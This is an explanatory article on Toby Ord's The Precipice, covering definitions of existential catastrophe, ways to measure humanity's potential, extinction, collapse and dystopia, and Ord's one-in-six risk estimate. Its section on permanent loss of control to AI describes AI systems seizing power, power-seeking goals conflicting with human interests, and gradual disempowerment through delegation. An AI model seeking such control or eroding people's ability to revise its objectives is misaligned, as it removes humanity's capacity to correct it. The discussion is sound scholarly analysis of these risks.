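# Toby Ord's The Precipice: existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential

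## The book and its definition of existential catastrophe

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is a book about existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This potential is what humanity could achieve in the futures still open to it. Ord argues that humans themselves have been the main source of existential risk since the first atomic explosion in 1945, that this risk has grown, and that people can still reduce it.

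Bloomsbury published the book in March 2020. Ord, then a philosopher at Oxford specialising in ethics, came to its topic late and, by his own account, reluctantly, after earlier work on global health and poverty. He advised the World Health Organization and the World Bank, pledged to give away at least a tenth of his income, and founded Giving What We Can, a society for people who want to do the same. He also helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Dr Toby Ord*, he is now a senior researcher at the initiative.

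Ord wrote for general readers, so he cut the jargon and defensive qualifications of academic prose and moved the technical material into endnotes and appendices, which fill about half the volume. Part One, "The Stakes", describes human history as a growth in power and asks why the loss of the future would matter. Part Two, "The Risks", covers the science of natural and man-made dangers. Part Three, "The Path Forward", compares and combines those dangers and proposes what to do about them. Ord estimates the total chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He covers only risks that meet his definition, so he sets aside "new dark ages", which would be terrible but which humanity could recover from.

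### From extinction to lost potential

Ord took the concept from Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. Car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and "terminal", a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. "Terminal" includes some harms short of death, such as permanent brain injury or a life sentence in prison at the personal scale. A global risk is terminal if it would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade would not count, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

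The concept was therefore wider than extinction from the start. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept that breadth and tightened the wording. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to bring intelligent life from Earth to a "premature" end, or to drastically and permanently ruin that life's chances of "desirable" development. The definition includes "premature" because everything ends eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, as Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. It includes "desirable" because intelligence could continue indefinitely without producing anything of worth.

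Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use a story to show why existential catastrophe should not be defined simply as extinction. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and nobody has a chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming becomes impossible for decades and the last people die. If existential catastrophe meant extinction, it would happen when the volcano erupted. But most of the damage was done thousands of years earlier, when the regime locked itself in. By the time of the eruption, humanity had very little left to lose, and something else would eventually have wiped it out anyway. Preventing the catastrophe would have required preventing the regime, because a food supply that could survive the eruption would have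 prolonged the tyranny.

Bostrom's definition already handles this case, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge, because the regime's arrival permanently destroys the potential. They objected that potential comes in degrees, and that Bostrom's wording leaves unclear whether an event counts when a little potential survives. They proposed instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an even chance of a future worth 100 units and will otherwise get nothing. The expected value is 50. If a regime then seizes power and the chance of the good future drops to one in a hundred, the expected value falls to 1. The good future is still possible, but 98 per cent of the expected value has gone,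 so the takeover is an existential catastrophe under the 2015 definition.

### What Ord's words cover

In the book, Ord returned to Bostrom's term "potential" and gave a much shorter definition: "An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." An existential risk is one that threatens to cause such a catastrophe. Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, which makes the definition memorable but leaves much of its meaning to the surrounding explanations. Michael Aird, who wrote a series of posts on the book for the research group Convergence Analysis, collected and tested several of those explanations.

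"Humanity" is the word in Ord's definition most likely to mislead, because he counts effects on animals and the rest of nature, as well as on people, when judging whether human actions are good or bad. He singles out human beings because, so far as anyone knows, only they respond to moral reasons. They can look at the world and decide to do what is best, and if they fail, that capacity disappears with them. The word also covers any new kinds of moral agent that human beings give rise to. Bostrom had earlier taken a similar view, arguing that the biological boundaries of a species do not track anything worth valuing. He thought it need not be a disaster if people changed themselves so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, and that permanently preventing all such change might be a disaster.

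Replacing humanity with a successor could still be an existential catastrophe. One of Ord's examples of a ruined future is a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable without realising it, such as machines that cannot feel. Such machines might still be moral agents, and so count as "humanity" in Ord's sense, in which case the loss would lie in what their future contained. Greaves adds that even then a loss isn't certain, since unfeeling machines could in principle create large numbers of other beings whose lives went very well.

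Ord's "destruction" of humanity's potential includes losses that are nearly total, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation that still allows some minor kinds of flourishing or leaves a remote chance of recovery. He keeps the threshold vague, requiring only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Aird, in the post for Convergence Analysis, would prefer the definition itself to refer to "the vast majority" of the potential. Because the test concerns the share of potential lost, an event that permanently removed a third of an enormous future would not qualify, even though the absolute loss might be far greater than that of any disaster in history. Aird puts such events in a separate category and warns that "non-existential" does not mean "unimportant".

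The destruction must also be permanent. Ord's definition, unlike Bostrom's, does not use the word, but Greaves notes that Ord's discussion makes the condition clear. It follows from his broad understanding of potential, which includes everything humanity could eventually do, even by means not yet invented. If people could one day recover from a loss, it did not destroy their potential. Ord makes the condition explicit in a later essay, *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, where he writes of "irrevocably destroying" the potential. Since he also counts as existential catastrophes some cases with a remote chance of recovery, "permanent" presumably means something like "almost certain never to be reversed".

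Ord drops Bostrom's separate clause about extinction because humanity's potential would be lost anyway if humanity died out. Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, both for this reason and because Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for roughly what Bostrom calls Earth-originating intelligent life. This seems right for nearly every case that anyone worries about. Ord's definition also makes Bostrom's word "premature" unnecessary, since humanity would lose little by ending after it had fulfilled its potential.

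The two definitions are less closely equivalent for pessimists about humanity's future. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, and explicitly says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad, all things considered. Under Ord's wording, extinction counts only because of the potential it destroys. Someone who believed that the human future held nothing worth having could therefore agree that human extinction meets Bostrom's definition but, on a natural reading of "potential", deny that it meets Ord's.

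### Catastrophe, risk, extinction and global disaster

People who write about this subject often confuse four ideas, the first two being the catastrophe and the risk of it. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because what people then knew left some probability of the worst outcome. An existential risk can therefore be real, in the sense that matters for decisions, even if the catastrophe was physically impossible. Careless wording can hide this difference. Aird's post for Convergence Analysis quotes a paper in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that each pandemic of a certain kind has a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Literally, that is the chance of creating a risk, but they almost certainly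 meant the chance of extinction itself.

An existential catastrophe can happen without human extinction, the end of the species, and vice versa. The surveillance state in the 2015 story destroys humanity's potential thousands of years before humans go extinct. *Homo sapiens* might also disappear without an existential catastrophe, by evolving into something at least as good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, because the phrase needs no explanation.

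A global catastrophe is any event that seriously damages human well-being worldwide. This is a far lower bar than existential catastrophe, which requires the loss of humanity's long-term potential.

In the first, a nuclear war kills 99 per cent of the world's population. The example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Bostrom quotes it. With today's population, about eighty million people would survive. If they and their descendants lived for some centuries without cities or writing and then rebuilt, the war would be a global catastrophe and the worst thing that had ever happened. But it would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have kept its long-term potential. It would still have carried existential risk, because the survivors could not have been sure that humanity would recover, or that in its weakened state it would survive another disaster.

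In the second case, the world's societies settle over several generations into a way of life that hides some grave injustice from them, and they gradually and permanently lose the habits and institutions that might have exposed it. Ord's own examples include worlds that forever fail to recognise some key form of harm. Nothing is physically destroyed, no one dies early, and the change cannot be traced to a particular day. If the injustice is large enough to remove most of the future's value, this is an existential catastrophe. Whether it is also a global catastrophe depends on whether good lives that never come about count as "damage". Ord compares such changes to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may determine the rest of the child's life.

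On this view, the catastrophe happens when recovery becomes impossible, which may be long before the worst effects arrive. Ord treats climate change this way, and his estimate for the next hundred years is the chance of passing a point of no return in that time. The catastrophe may also happen long before anybody finds out. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everybody else still rationally hopes to overthrow it. If the public later learns the truth, intuitively the discovery is only evidence of a catastrophe that happened when the regime took over. Greaves prefers a definition that fits this intuition, though she allows that one could reasonably resist it.

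### Moral agents with no link to humanity

Ord's "humanity" includes moral agents that humans bring about. In another post for Convergence Analysis, Aird asks about moral agents that humans did not bring about. A new intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans went extinct or left the planet for good. There may also be intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, now or later. This raises the question of whether a definition meant to track the loss of everything valuable should ignore these agents.

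Aird considers and rejects a wider definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of the long-term potential for value in the universe. Under that definition, the end of humanity might not count as an existential catastrophe if some distant civilisation were going to fill its galaxies with flourishing life anyway, and nobody could classify any event without first knowing about such civilisations. Aird keeps Ord's definition and accepts that, under it, an existential catastrophe could turn out not to be overwhelmingly bad, or even not bad at all, depending on who else exists and what they would do with humanity's part of the universe.

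Greaves agrees about aliens, since what matters is how much value an event destroys, not its share of the cosmic total. She is less worried about humans being replaced on Earth. A takeover by a competitor species need not be a catastrophe if that species had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made human beings matter. The terms "humanity" and "Earth-originating intelligent life" differ here, because a species that evolved independently after our extinction would be Earth-originating intelligent life but not part of humanity. Aird gives this as the reason for preferring to speak of humanity or its "descendants".

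Bostrom, whose phrase this is, thinks it far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve in the billion or so years for which the Earth may stay habitable, and less likely still if the disaster that killed humans also killed the great apes. A successor also might not have the qualities that people have reason to value. Aird likewise doubts that the possibility of unrelated moral agents should greatly change how much people value reducing existential risk.

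## Long-term potential and three ways to lose it: extinction, collapse and dystopia

Knowing whether an event has destroyed humanity's potential requires a way to measure that potential. Ord leaves the measure open in the main text and considers possible measures in an endnote, while Greaves works through three.

### Measuring potential

The simplest measure of potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, however unlikely. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, since a future that has become impossible presumably stays impossible. Another measure is expected value, the probability-weighted average introduced earlier. In his note, Ord also considers a variant, the expected value of the future assuming humanity acts as well as it can.

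Greaves tests the measures on a global dictatorship whose structure and technology make it very likely to last until humans die out. People have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future was equally likely to be worth 100 or 0 before the takeover, is worth 0 if the regime lasts, and would return to the old odds if people overthrew it. The best possible future is still worth 100, so by that measure humanity has lost nothing, but expected value has fallen from 50 to 0.5. Greaves thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe, because a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing the regime is welcome but far too small to disqualify it.

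She also doubts that any future becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. Counting only realistic possibilities brings in probabilities, because "realistic" here has to mean "probable enough", and it is then natural to use expected value.

The variant that assumes good conduct is closer to the everyday meaning of "potential", since a gifted student who never opens a book still has potential. Greaves objects that many of the catastrophes people worry about are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well. If everyone followed the best possible course, dictators would give up power, so the assumption removes a danger that the definition should cover. This problem is hard to avoid under Ord's own explanation of potential, which Convergence Analysis quotes. He describes it as what humanity can achieve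 through "the combined actions of each and every human", which includes dictators. One could assume good conduct only from the regime's subjects, but then somebody would have to decide, case by case, whose conduct to idealise.

Greaves concludes that a workable notion of potential amounts to expected value. This seems right for the dictatorship, but another of her cases shows that the two can differ. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and leave no descendants. After 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as the loss from extinction, yet the people of 2200 still have all their options. Greaves suggests that one might exclude such cases by adding a condition of permanence, which Ord already intends.

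If the people in the first example do overthrow their dictators, expected value jumps from 0.5 back to 50. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. They suggest that the origin of life on Earth was probably another example. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. With the new term, we can say that the takeover really was a catastrophe, worth almost any effort to avoid given the evidence at the time, even though things later turned out much better than anyone had reason to expect.

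If the last chance of escape disappears instead, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as a second existential catastrophe. In the example, it removes only half a unit of value, compared with 49.5 for the takeover, but it qualifies because they judge an event by the fraction of the remaining value it removes.

### Extinction and successors

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with civilisation in "a terrible form, with little or no value".

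Ord's broad use of "humanity" complicates extinction, which otherwise looks like the simplest of the three. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define human extinction biologically, as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. They classify it as existential because they assume it would also end humanity's prospects. They add that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects must say what continuity requires and revise the classification.

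Ord's "humanity" includes any new moral agents that humans give rise to, so the end of the human species would not always count as extinction in his scheme. If unfeeling machines replaced every human being, the type of catastrophe would depend on whether the machines were moral agents. If they were, humanity in Ord's sense would survive along with civilisation, and a worthless future would be a dystopia. If they were not, the catastrophe would be extinction, even if the machines kept the factories running.

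Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish completed extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce. If everyone alive became sterile and no technology could ever reverse it, the last person might not die for a century, but on Ord's account the catastrophe would already have happened.

### Unrecoverable collapse

Humans would go extinct only if every group of people died, and groups live in very different places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Even an extremely deadly disaster would therefore probably leave some survivors, and humanity's long-term potential would then depend on whether they could rebuild.

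In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord described an unrecoverable collapse in which a catastrophe brings down civilisation and ruins the environment, leaving people as foragers forever, unable to rebuild. A collapse from which survivors recovered after ten thousand years would not qualify. Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so the recovery would have used up less than a thousandth of the time available.

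Ord thinks that survivors could usually rebuild, partly because people have built civilisations from nothing several times. He notes that farming began independently in the Middle East, east Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, New Guinea and several parts of the Americas, so the step from foraging to farming was evidently not a single stroke of luck. But the Industrial Revolution happened only once, so the many origins of farming are weak evidence that survivors would industrialise again. Farming also arose where, in Ord's words, "the climate and local species were suitable", and a ruined environment might no longer provide those conditions.

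William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, discusses industrial recovery in *What We Owe the Future*, and the video channel A Happier World summarises his chapter on collapse. If 99 per cent of people died, the world's population would fall to about its level in 2500 BC, but the survivors would have machines to take apart and copy, and access to humanity's accumulated knowledge. Some would probably know how to farm, and there is a decent chance that others would be engineers or chemists. Recovery might still take centuries. The main risk to it is a shortage of coal, which survivors would probably need before they could make renewable energy equipment. People today are rapidly using up the coal that is easiest to reach.

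The historical precedents for recovery are encouraging but weak. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and the population recovered in about two centuries. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bombing, but it had the rest of Japan to draw on. A Happier World notes that no collapse on record has killed more than a fifth of the world's people.

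*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover, describing recovery mainly by how much a civilisation regains and how long the delay lasts. People can improve both in advance, for instance by storing "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault already stores more than a million seed samples to protect crop diversity. The model gives a reason to think that preparation would help, but it cannot establish how likely real survivors would be to recover. Stored instructions would also be of little use to survivors who could not understand them or lacked the tools to follow them.

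The best opposing evidence concerns a much harsher disaster. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines what survivors could eat if they could no longer farm. Most ways of producing food without plants depend on electricity and on equipment that small groups would struggle to make. Gas turbine power plants, for example, need important parts replaced every few years. The optimistic case relies heavily on salvaged machinery, which might therefore fail long before anyone could manufacture a replacement.

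But a group that ran out of food would die, and if every group did, humanity would be extinct. For people to remain foragers forever, the environment would have to be permanently too poor for farming but still good enough to supply wild food, which seems a fairly narrow range. A broader possibility, which Greaves lists among existential catastrophes, is that people survive at subsistence level and advanced technology never returns. A shortage of accessible coal could contribute to this even if farming recovered.

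Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on the subject for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, said in a comment on A Happier World's summary that he thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. He thinks it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a strict standard for calling a collapse irreversible. Neither a low chance of recovery nor failure to recover by a particular date is enough. If people eventually recovered from a collapse against odds of a hundred to one, it was never irreversible by this standard. Under the expected-value definition, the same collapse was an existential catastrophe when it happened, and the recovery was a eucatastrophe.

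### Unrecoverable dystopia

Ord uses "dystopia" to mean a civilisation with little or no value. He divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes the division and adds examples.

An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest. Ord's example in the Fitch interview is "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime gains global power and forces people into extremely constrained lives. The dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of escape is also an enforced dystopia.

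An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The EA Forum entry gives the writer Scott Alexander's example of a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys because the others would kill anyone who refused. They could end it if they all stopped at once, but they have no way to coordinate.

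A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want. The entry's example is a scenario from Bostrom in which people hand over more and more activity to AI agents or digital copies of human minds until no conscious being is left. This could happen because computers turn out to be incapable of consciousness, or because competition favours unconscious agents that run more efficiently. The resulting society might be technologically advanced, and its members might insist that their lives were worth living. It is odd to say that beings without experiences "desire" anything, so "desired" has to refer to what they choose and work to maintain.

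Whether a world counts as a dystopia can depend on one's moral theory. On most theories of well-being, Bostrom's unconscious society is a disaster. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might disagree, since nobody in it suffers. The EA Forum entry describes a world where everyone permanently enjoys the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might have to call even this a dystopia if far happier worlds had been achievable.

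### Potential that nobody uses

Humanity might also keep all its options open but never make good use of them. Even without tyranny or collapse, people could spend their time on things of little worth. Aird raises this possibility at the end of his post for Convergence Analysis. Ord's definition does not cover it, because nothing has destroyed the potential.

*Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field's founding ideas, says they include the view that failing to realise humanity's potential would itself be an existential catastrophe. This is closer to Bostrom's view than to Ord's. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom compares humanity's prospects with the most optimistic future it could reach, so merely failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe.

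Plain expected value does not capture this kind of waste well. If humanity was always likely to squander its chances, expected value was low from the start and no event reduced it. The variant that Greaves rejected is more useful here. The gap between the expected value if humanity acted well and the actual expected value reasonably measures the potential likely to go unused.

How much this matters depends on whether middling futures are likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that such futures deserve far more attention. It criticises Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok", under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. Bostrom has suggested that they may be, because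 many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually move towards the best path. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would then achieve, say, 90 per cent.

*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that people may never work out what is good, or may work it out and not care. A dictator might even avoid learning the truth about morality so that it doesn't change his mind. People who are free and very rich might spend their resources on building endless temples to a favoured god.

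Value might also have an upper limit. A hundred billion people might one day live happily and freely on a restored Earth or beyond it, with no war and very little suffering. Common sense suggests that this would already be a large part of the best that could happen. Hardly anyone would swap it for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better. If common sense is right, such a society would leave little of its potential unused. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the idea as intuitive but concludes that it does not justify Maxipok.

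The article also gives an example in which the rule leads people astray. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but its permanent authoritarianism would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Compared with a baseline *b*, an action *x* changes expected value by

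$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

The left term is the gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the right term is the change in how good the surviving future is. If the future without a world government is worth 100, the government adds 1 unit through safety and subtracts 5 through authoritarianism, a net loss of 4. Creating the government would still be the right choice under Maxipok. The loss from authoritarianism differs from waste because the government closes off better futures instead of leaving them unused. But at 5 per cent, it is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

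### Permanent loss of control to AI

People might survive and even prosper after permanently losing control of their future to AI systems. Ord compares humans with chimpanzees, which are intelligent but live at the mercy of a more intelligent species. In the Fitch interview, he asks whether humanity would already have ceded its power to an AI system that could outperform people at almost every task.

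Some versions fit Ord's scheme easily. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but preserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have preserved giant pandas. Humans survive and civilisation continues, so this would count as a dystopia.

Sienicki and Sienicki instead list permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. They define it as humanity permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. They draw on Joe Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI to describe one way this could happen. Highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human interests might better achieve those goals by gaining control over their surroundings.

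Humanity could also be disempowered without a hostile takeover, if people and institutions delegate one decision after another to AI systems because the systems are more reliable. Each step is reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could challenge a decision or change the systems' objectives. People can delegate decisions and keep meaningful control without supervising every action, as long as they can still revise the arrangement.

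Giving disempowerment its own category does not settle whether it is always an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki say that to count as one, it must be extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential. The hard case is one in which AI systems take permanent control and govern superbly. Suppose they raise the expected value of the future from 50 to 90. By the expected-value test, this comes close to a eucatastrophe. If potential means what humans can achieve through their own actions, most of it is gone. But if the AI systems are moral agents, they belong to "humanity" in Ord's sense, and humanity has not lost control.

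Much of this disagreement is about whether self-government matters in itself or only as a means to a good future. People who value it in itself can say that a world without it was never worth 90. People who value it only as a means still have a reason to worry, because if the estimate of 90 turned out to be wrong, nobody could take control back.

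## The Precipice: a period of high risk from human action

Ord believes that humanity has been in far greater danger of destroying its potential since 1945 than ever before. He calls this period of high risk the Precipice and dates it from the first atomic test, because he thinks that was when the threat from human action first exceeded the threat from nature. The first bombs could not have ended humanity by themselves, but much more powerful ones soon followed. Seven years after Hiroshima, a single thermonuclear device released more energy than all the explosives used in the Second World War.

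The Precipice is a period of human history, like the Enlightenment, and Ord expects it to end within a few centuries. It is easy to confuse with the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which human activity dominates the environment, but geological epochs typically last millions of years. The Anthropocene might also start with the first atomic test, though mainly because that would be a convenient date.

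Ord argues that natural disasters pose very little existential risk. Human action now poses much more, and the risk keeps growing because people gain power faster than they gain the wisdom to use it safely. Humanity could not survive many centuries at this level of risk, so the period must end fairly soon, either because people lower the risk for good or because an existential catastrophe occurs. Ord takes the contrast between power and wisdom from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote of a "time of perils" that technological civilisations may or may not survive.

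### How low natural risk is

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which is evidence that natural risk is low. Ord explained why in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). If the risk of extinction had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. At a risk of one in 2,000 per century, it would have been 37 per cent, so our survival can't rule out a risk of that size. Mammal species typically last about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, and in a 2019 talk Ord used the fossil record to set a tighter limit of about one in 10,000 per century on the total natural risk.

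This limit also covers undiscovered dangers, which matters because scientists identified many of the known ones very recently. They confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters. The limit applies to extinction, which is much rarer than disaster. The chance of a supervolcanic eruption is about one in 200 per century, but Ord puts the existential risk from one at only one in 10,000, since people have survived such eruptions before.

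Survivorship bias is an obvious worry, because anyone able to ask the question would find that their species had survived, however dangerous the universe was. Ord replies with an argument that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark applied to a different cosmic danger. If the risk had been 50 per cent per century, a species that evolved ten centuries earlier would have been about a thousand times more likely to survive long enough to ask. Nearly all observers would then live about as early in the universe's history as possible. Humans apparently do not, if equally habitable planets formed a billion years before the Earth.

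The evidence is weaker for collapse than for extinction because civilisation has a much shorter record of survival than the species. People began farming only about 10,000 years ago.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

Human-made risk has no comparable track record. Ord's main historical evidence is how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war in October 1962, after the Soviets put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

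On 27 October, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no radio contact and thought that war might already have started. He ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the flotilla's other three submarines, the consent of the captain and the political officer would have been enough. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused his consent.

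The same day, a Soviet general in Cuba shot down an American spy plane against the orders of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. President Kennedy had agreed in advance to answer such an attack with an immediate strike on Cuba, but changed his mind. American leaders assumed that a conventional attack would meet a conventional response. They did not know that the Soviet forces had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons for use against an invasion fleet. Khrushchev had let the local commander decide whether to fire them. He later took back that permission, but came to fear that his troops would disobey.

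Shortly after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy put the chance of it ending in nuclear war at between one in three and even. His adviser Paul Nitze put it at 10 per cent. Ord, drawing on later revelations, estimates between 10 and 50 per cent.

Ord warns against treating these chances of nuclear war as chances of the end of humanity. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, he says scientists know of no way that an all-out war with the arsenals of 2020 would lead to extinction. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that governments can stumble towards a war neither side wants, but much weaker evidence about existential risk. Ord puts existential risk for the whole twentieth century at only about one in a hundred.

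### One in six

His estimate for the next hundred years is far higher, mostly because of newer technologies. He gives the figures in Table 6.1 of the book.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
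| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

"Unaligned" AI means AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Ord describes his one in ten estimate for this risk as a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than themselves this century, multiplied by a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of their future. He considers engineered pandemics hundreds of times riskier than natural ones because somebody may design a pathogen to kill everyone, whereas natural pathogens evolve to spread, and kill their hosts only when that helps them do so. His figure for unforeseen risks reflects how hard it would have been, fifty or a hundred years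 ago, to predict the dangers that now seem greatest.

The entries add up to about 19 per cent. This sum slightly overstates the total risk because it counts twice any future in which two of the dangers would each have been enough to cause a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the total would be about 18 per cent. It would be lower if they tended to occur together, as they might if a world careless about one danger was careless about the rest. Ord's estimate of one in six is about 17 per cent, so the small remaining difference could come from the risks tending to occur together or from rounding.

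The total allows for people's efforts to protect themselves. Ord expects growing alarm, and perhaps some near misses, to prompt a response as the dangerous technologies mature. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate would be about one in three if the world mostly went on ignoring the risks. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets, one of which he expects humanity to remove.

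### Why such risk cannot last

At a constant risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.16.$$

If the risk stayed at its current level, humanity would have roughly an even chance of lasting four centuries. Ord expects the risk to keep rising if humanity's power continues to grow faster than its wisdom, which would make the odds worse.

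This step depends heavily on the size of the estimate. Ord says that each entry in his table could easily be three times too high or too low. If the true risk per century were a third of his total, humanity would have a 56 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries. If it were 1 per cent, the chance would be 90 per cent, and Ord accepts that the period could then last a very long time. The claim that the period must end within a few centuries therefore requires either a risk near his estimate or one that keeps growing.

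### Other forecasters

Many people give lower estimates than Ord. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, including 0.38 per cent from AI. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 per cent.

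Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods. The tournament asked about extinction, or a fall in population to below 5,000, by 2100. Ord also counts collapse and dystopia, and his hundred years run to 2120. But they also disagree about the risks themselves. Ord and the superforecasters rank the main risks in the same order, but the ratios between them differ, contrary to the institute's account. Ord thinks AI is a hundred times riskier than nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figures make it about five times riskier. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01 per cent.

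Some of the disagreement about AI came from different views on timing. In a later survey, superforecasters raised their estimate of the risk from AI from about 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. After four years of rapid progress, the higher estimate is probably more relevant. The superforecasters' track record also gives little reason to trust them over the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

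More recent forecasts are also mostly below Ord's, though they measure different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, as of March 2026, was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. It compares this with Ord's one in six, which it wrongly describes as a chance of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, if AI progress is rapid up to 2030. If progress is slow, the estimate was 2 per cent. Humanity would probably recover from most catastrophes of this kind.

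Ord is an outlier in some comparisons but not others. In a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, included in Aird's (2020) database of estimates, the median answer was a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of the book, gave much lower estimates: 0.05 per cent for the risk from unaligned AI and 0.0002 per cent for the extinction risk from engineered pandemics. He asked readers not to take these numbers very seriously either. Replacing Ord's figures with these two lowers his total to about 6 per cent, nearly all of it from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, where the evidence is weakest.

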